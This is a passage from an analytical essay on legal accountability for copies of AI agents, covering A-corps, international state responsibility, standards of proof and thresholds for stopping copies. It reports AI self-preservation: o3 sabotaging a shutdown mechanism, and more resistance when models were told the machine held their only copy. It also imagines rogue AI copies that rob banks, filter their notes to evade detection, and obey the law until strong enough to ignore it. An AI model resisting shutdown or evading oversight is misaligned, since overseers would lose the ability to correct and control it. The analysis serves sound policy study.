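There is some evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they read that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The models could also have been reacting to a more dramatic warning.

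The message board provides better evidence, but it is mixed. Some agents behaved like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. One got permission on condition that it accept "permadeath". Threatening to shut down an agent like that is unlikely to deter it. But several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they weren't giving up much. Another agent planned an experiment on the scoring system but removed it minutes before finishing, because the risk to its own score was too high. Such an agent might well respond to a threat aimed at it alone.

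### Tying copies to property

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would give AIs a reason to sort themselves into groups, so nobody would have to work out the goals of millions of AIs.

Humans would own an A-corp and AIs would run it. Like other companies, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners and the public keys that others use to check its signatures. The owners would give the private key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs. The manager might let one instance read network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank dealing with an instance would check its credentials and wouldn't need to know whether it was the same instance as yesterday.

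Anything done with the credentials would count as the A-corp's act, even if the AI that did it had gone beyond its orders. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability when an employee goes beyond orders, but an A-corp couldn't. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but they could lose more if, for instance, they ordered the harm themselves or gave the company too little money to cover its likely debts.

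This would solve the thin problem fairly directly, because every A-corp could be traced to a named human. To solve the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on AIs' need for computing power and money, whatever their goals. A manager that gives full access to an AI with different goals may lose everything the A-corp owns, so it will share control only with AIs it trusts to share its goals. The copy booking Istanbul might let the copy booking Copenhagen arrange a taxi to the airport, but nothing else. Managers will make mistakes, but A-corps whose members work against each other will waste their money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents, and a fine would then fall on the AIs that could have prevented the harm.

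A copy's responsibility for another copy's acts would thus come from belonging to the same company. If one of the tenant's 200 copies robbed a bank in the A-corp's name, all 200 would lose money, but the 800 copies elsewhere would lose nothing.

The argument for this is plausible but mostly untested. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models respond to changes in legal penalties. This supports the claim that fines can influence an AI, but the simulation doesn't test whether AIs would sort themselves by their goals. Selection also works slowly, so a badly run A-corp might rob several banks before it ran out of money.

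The credentials would also help less with a break-in than with a purchase, because they identify whoever uses them and an intruder doesn't need to use them to break in. The bank's investigators would have to find something the attacker bought with its credentials, such as the rented server. Because the law would treat any use of the key as the A-corp's own act, someone who stole the key could frame the A-corp effectively. Arbel and colleagues see the strict rule as a reason to guard keys well, but Turla's theft of Iranian hackers' keys shows that even professionals sometimes fail to do so.

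### AIs that stay outside

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian cannot check an AI driver's credentials before being hit by its car, and a money launderer may prefer not to know who the customer is. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for AIs that take significant actions in public, and to require businesses to check that registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

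An unregistered AI would have no legal way to own property or enforce a contract. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a person without a bank account. Sellers of computing power would have good reason to prefer registered customers, so a model that copied its weights to a secret server would have trouble paying to run them. Weights stored in a folder can't do anything, and Arbel and colleagues liken them to DNA in a test tube.

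A tenant would be an outsider of this kind, with no human owner to register. But it already rents machines, and the company that supplies them could keep accepting its money regardless of other countries' laws. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents operate across borders and hope that countries will recognise each other's registers, but that would do little about a country that doesn't want to join. The rules would have more effect on accounts and services the tenant uses abroad. The tenant might also pay a company to pose as its owner, and the bank could then at least sue that company.

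In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed something similar, sending its congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents. These companies would have to include the word "Automatizada" in their names and pay from their assets for harm their agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that making AIs into legal persons would give them a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three authors as *How to Count AIs*, responds that AIs are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously. The three authors agree that the bill is dangerous as it stands, because it has no key registry and doesn't require owners to be disclosed, so victims couldn't tell which company's agents had harmed them.

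This answers part of Harari's objection. Registration makes an AI easier to sue, but the right to own property also makes it more powerful, and an AI could obey the law until it was strong enough to ignore it. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts could watch an A-corp's assets and seize them, and that other A-corps with a stake in the legal order would help defend it. That might work against one rogue A-corp, but it would be less reassuring if most of the others ran on the same weights.

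Shared punishment also needs a justification for including the copies that did nothing. Suppose a court fines the tenant's A-corp, and all 200 copies lose some of their computing power for a robbery that one of them committed. If the others could read its notes and revoke its credentials, the fine gives them a reason to keep watch, and they have little ground to object that the robbery wasn't their responsibility. If each copy worked alone and couldn't see what the others were doing, the fine would punish 199 of them for a robbery they couldn't prevent, and it wouldn't make another robbery less likely unless the robber itself cared about the money.

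## How sure to be before acting against a copy

Few courts could fine a tenant that keeps its money and machines in a state that tolerates it. The bank's government would have to hold the host state to account or act against the copies itself, for instance by cutting off their connections. Either could harm someone innocent if investigators are wrong, so how sure they need to be depends on what the government plans to do and to whom.

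### When a state answers for someone else's attack

Lawyers usually start from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles adopted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under article 4, a state answers for its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that these organs can include a group with no official status if it depends completely on the state and has no autonomy. The state also answers for officers who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity. A tenant that only rents machines in the country is neither such a group nor a state officer.

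Article 8 covers a person or group that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Most lawyers apply the stricter of the two control tests, effective control, which requires the state to control the particular operation from start to finish and be able to make it fail. Chen and colleagues conclude that even funding hackers or giving them tools is not enough.

The article also refers to "a person or group of persons", and a tenant may be neither. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* treats AI-enabled cyber capabilities as tools that people use. That works if officials in the host state point the copies at a bank, because the attack is then the officials' own act, but not if the copies picked the bank themselves.

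Under article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards if it acknowledges an act and adopts it as its own. Approving of the attack or profiting from it isn't enough. But some experts think a state might adopt an attack by using its own cyber forces to shield the attackers from attempts to stop them. A host state that defended the tenant's servers during the robbery would therefore risk becoming responsible for it.

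### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

If none of these articles applies, the bank's government can still argue that the host state failed to stop harm coming from its territory. The main precedent is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held a state responsible without finding out who had carried out the attack.

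In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 officers and men died. Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines but hardly tried to prove it. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice sent experts to the port to check his account. It decided that such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and the minelayers remained unknown.

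The Court nevertheless held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and did nothing to warn the ships. The evidence was circumstantial. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When the British found the minefield, Albania protested about their ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Laying the mines would have taken over two hours, and the nearest was 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts ran a blacked-out motor boat past a look-out post on a moonless night, and people at the post could see and hear it. On the day of the explosions, the Albanians had almost two hours' notice that the British ships were coming.

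The Court relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. To use this argument, the bank's government would have to show that the attack came from the host state's territory, and that the host knew about it and could have done something. It wouldn't have to show which copy was responsible, so its case against the host would be no weaker if investigators couldn't tell the tenant's 200 copies apart. Even if they were 93% sure that the tenant did it, each copy would have less than a 0.5% chance of being the robber, which is far too low to support a case against any one of them.

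A false flag also matters less, because an attack relayed through the tenant's servers to frame the tenant still passes through the host state. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group think a state must stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in its infrastructure or merely passes through it.

The Court again separated the two kinds of responsibility in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), which Bosnia brought against Serbia. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its obligation to prevent it (Palassis, 2017). That obligation comes from a treaty about one exceptionally grave crime, so the judgment is only a loose guide to a state's duties towards a foreign bank.

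### What the host state knew

Proving knowledge would probably be the hardest part. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that controlling a territory doesn't prove that a state knew what happened there, and doesn't shift the burden of proof to it. But because a victim can't investigate inside another country, the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". It added that a state can't just plead ignorance when asked for an explanation.

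Some judges thought even this went too far. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* expresses doubt that indirect evidence could make one state responsible to another, and points out that nobody had discovered who laid the mines. Judge Zoričić objected that the Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather, and that a new and inexperienced government might behave oddly without being guilty.

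These objections are stronger when the weapon is an AI agent. A coastguard can see a ship 500 metres away, but an encrypted connection from a rented server looks like millions of others. The host state could know all about the server's tenant without knowing about this robbery. The bank's government could partly solve this problem by sending the host the addresses and times of the attack while it is still going on, because the host could then no longer claim not to know. A warning would come too late for an attack that is over in ten minutes, but a host that had ignored five earlier warnings would have trouble claiming that the sixth attack surprised it.

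It is also unclear how binding the duty is in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts committed with computers, but this norm is voluntary. The group also cautioned that attributing an attack to a state may require more than signs that it came from that state's territory or infrastructure. Chatham House (2026) lists due diligence among the rules that apply to hackers who work as proxies for states, but warns that international law has important limits in constraining or punishing them. A theft from one private bank might also not be serious enough to count as a breach.

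### How strong the evidence has to be

International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that lawyers commonly use. A US intelligence guide to cyber attribution, which Eichensehr quotes, defines two of its confidence levels in similar language.

| Standard of proof | What it requires | Matching US intelligence level |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains | High confidence |
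| Clear and convincing | The claim is much more likely true than untrue | Moderate confidence |
| Preponderance of evidence | The evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it | None given |
| Prima facie | The evidence is enough unless the other side rebuts it | None given |

Eichensehr doubts that the words mean the same thing in an intelligence agency as in a courtroom, since no judge reviews how analysts use them. The guide's definition of high confidence is also stricter than Sophos's, which allows for a few gaps in the intelligence. So a government and a security firm may mean different things by "high confidence".

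The Court's wording of the standard of proof varies. In the genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, which sounds slightly easier to meet. But in the Corfu case, it required the evidence of what Albania knew to exclude reasonable doubt. A government that accuses a host state of failing to act therefore shouldn't count on a much lower standard, and its case is easier mainly because it has fewer things to prove.

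The Court doesn't convert these phrases into percentages. A 93% probability leaves about one chance in 14 that the tenant is innocent. That is hard to call fully conclusive, though it might count as clear and convincing. A probability of 56% would satisfy only the two lowest standards.

Outside court, a government has to decide for itself when it has enough evidence. The United States says only that states must act reasonably under the circumstances, and Britain says that the victim must be confident. Chen and colleagues report a prevailing view that the evidence should be stronger when the planned response is more severe. Their Chinese members think a state needs to meet some minimum standard before it responds, even if nobody can define it exactly. But their European members think that international law sets no standard outside court, and that a state that responds to the wrong party bears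 the consequences.

They also disagree about evidence that a state obtained illegally, which matters if the bank's government hacks into the tenant's machines to look for the culprit. The Chinese members would in principle exclude such evidence. The Europeans would let a state rely on it, but hold the state responsible for the hacking. The Corfu case gives some support to the European view. Britain had swept the channel against Albania's wishes to secure the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice ruled unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty, but still used the evidence.

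### Whether accusers have to publish their evidence

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands say international law doesn't require them to reveal the evidence behind an accusation. Chen and colleagues found no state whose published legal position accepts such a duty, although Russia has argued that nobody should publicly blame a state without providing technical evidence.

Governments publish very different amounts of evidence when they attribute attacks. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it gave its evidence in a single press release. After security experts publicly expressed doubt, the FBI added that the hackers had mistakenly exposed internet addresses that only North Korea used. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, by Banks (2017), describes a US report on the Russian hack of the Democratic Party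 that included malware samples but little forensic evidence to confirm who was behind it.

Eichensehr thinks states should create a legal duty for governments that publicly accuse another state of an attack to provide enough evidence for others to crosscheck the claim. Outsiders could repeat the analysis or combine the published evidence with their own. A government could still keep an attack secret, but if it made a public accusation, this minimum would apply even if it planned no further response. Her model is Mandiant's report on APT1, which came with technical appendices that other analysts could use.

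She argues in part that false accusations can distort the law. Suppose one state wrongly blames another for a power cut and publishes no evidence that anyone could refute. The accuser can then claim that states already treat power grids as fair targets, and attack one itself.

One objection is that publishing evidence exposes intelligence sources. Eichensehr replies that the US has published detailed indictments anyway, that private firms often find similar evidence without secret sources, and that a government can stay silent if it has to. She accepts that there might be fewer public accusations as a result, and would rather have a few credible ones.

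Her proposal would work less well for naming a copy. Outside analysts could check a published fingerprint or list of servers, which would support a claim about the model or the tenant, but the evidence that singles out one copy is more likely to be in a hardware company's files or on a disk, where they can't look. Publishing that evidence also has a particular drawback when the suspect is a group of AI copies. If the government reveals that it caught a copy through a string planted in the copy's notes, all 200 copies can read about it and start filtering their notes, and anyone who wants to frame a copy learns what to plant.

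### A threshold for acting

A government that can't be certain can still compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the tenant is guilty, W the cost of wrongly stopping an innocent tenant and M the cost of failing to stop a guilty one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > W / (W + M)

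If a wrongful stop does 3 units of harm and a miss does 1, the government should act only when it is more than 75% sure it has the right copy. At 93%, the expected harm is 0.21 from acting and 0.93 from waiting, so it should act. At 56%, the expected harm is 1.32 from acting and 0.56 from waiting, so it should wait. The two probabilities differ only in the investigators' guess about framing, so the decision can depend on that guess.

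M and W are guesses too. M should include only the harm that stopping the copy would prevent, such as future robberies, and not money already lost. W should include the losses of anyone who relies on the tenant, possible retaliation by the host state, and legal liability.

The legal part of W can be large. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may use to make another state stop or repair a wrong. In *Countermeasures*, its commentary on this part of the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission warns that a state which relies on its own assessment acts "at its peril" and may be responsible for a wrongful act of its own if that assessment is wrong. A careful estimate of 93% is therefore no defence in the 7% of cases where the tenant was innocent and the host had done nothing wrong.

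Countermeasures also can't involve force or serve as punishment. They have to be proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible, and the injured state has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* stresses that they're lawful only against the responsible state. If the tenant robbed the bank from a server in a third country, the bank's government can't disable that country's network because of wrongdoing by the tenant's host country. Unfriendly but legal acts, such as many embargoes, don't need this justification.

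The formula and the courts seem to conflict when an attack is very serious. Judges want more certainty for graver charges. But if the harm from a miss is 9 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 25%, and a government following the formula could act against a tenant that is probably innocent. The conflict is partly resolved because a government facing a grave attack usually considers a harsher response, which raises W too. If W also rises ninefold, to 27, the threshold goes back to 75%. Some conflict remains, however. A government that expects another attack tomorrow may have good reason to block some traffic on a 30% suspicion, but it should not announce that the tenant is guilty.

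### Which copies to stop

The formula also assumes that a stop would prevent all the harm. If it would prevent only a fifth, because the tenant has copies elsewhere, M falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold rises to about 94%, so even the 93% case falls below it.

How much a stop prevents depends on which unit the government can stop. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What investigators have to know | What could still go on | Who may suffer without having done anything |
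|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one instance | Which run carried out the attack | The same plan, in a successor or another copy | The wrong instance, if they are mistaken |
| Revoke keys | Which passwords or keys the attacker used | Attacks with new or undiscovered keys | Anyone who shares the keys |
| Isolate the tenant | That the attack came from the tenant | Attacks from copies outside its known machines | Up to 199 copies, and people who rely on them |
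| Stop every copy | Which model it was | Attacks by copies that nobody can reach | Up to 999 copies and their users |

Pausing one instance does the least damage if investigators are wrong. It can also preserve evidence, because someone can save the instance's memory before the machine shuts down. But investigators need to know which instance carried out the attack, which is the hardest thing to find out, and they need the cooperation of whoever controls the machine.

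Pausing one copy may also achieve very little. Suppose that any of the tenant's 200 copies would rob a bank if it found a way in, and that each has an independent 1% chance of finding one this year. Pausing one copy lowers the chance of at least one robbery from 86.6% (1 − 0.99^200) to 86.5%. The tenant could also replace the copy. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists starting additional copies among the ways such agents might improve their capabilities. But if only one line of instances has the plan and the stolen passwords, pausing that line and keeping its notes away from the others might prevent most of the harm, so it would be worth the effort of finding it.

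A defender can often revoke keys without knowing which copy attacked. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials before it knew who had taken them. The bank can likewise replace its own passwords, and doing so by mistake causes only some inconvenience. With W at 0.05 and M at 1, the threshold is about 5%. Revoking the keys to the tenant's accounts on outside services is more drastic and needs better evidence, since the tenant may use those accounts for legitimate business.

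Isolating the tenant would be more effective. Networks abroad could refuse its traffic even if the host state did nothing, although the tenant could get around this with relays. Investigators would need to know only that the tenant was responsible, so they could use the 93% figure directly.

The 75% threshold applies only if the tenant counts as a single party, so that stopping a guilty tenant wrongs nobody. Suppose one copy robbed the bank without the others' knowledge, and the harm of 3 comes from stopping 200 innocent copies at 0.015 each. Isolating the tenant then wrongs 199 copies, a harm of almost 3, even when investigators have correctly traced the attack to that tenant. Since a stop prevents harm worth at most 1, no amount of evidence against the tenant would justify it. Whether the copies share responsibility for each other's acts can therefore matter more to this decision than whether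 the evidence supports 93% or 99%. Even if copies cannot be wronged, the losses of the tenant's customers still count.

Stopping every copy of the model would remove the need to identify the copy or the tenant. At the same 0.015 per copy, the total loss would be about 15, so this makes sense only if the model is likely to do much more damage. It may also be impossible. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can start another copy. If it hasn't, it can shut down the copies it hosts and perhaps persuade its customers to stop theirs, but it can't shut down copies that a tenant runs on its own machines. An order to stop every copy might then shut down most of the 800 copies elsewhere and leave the tenant's 200 running.
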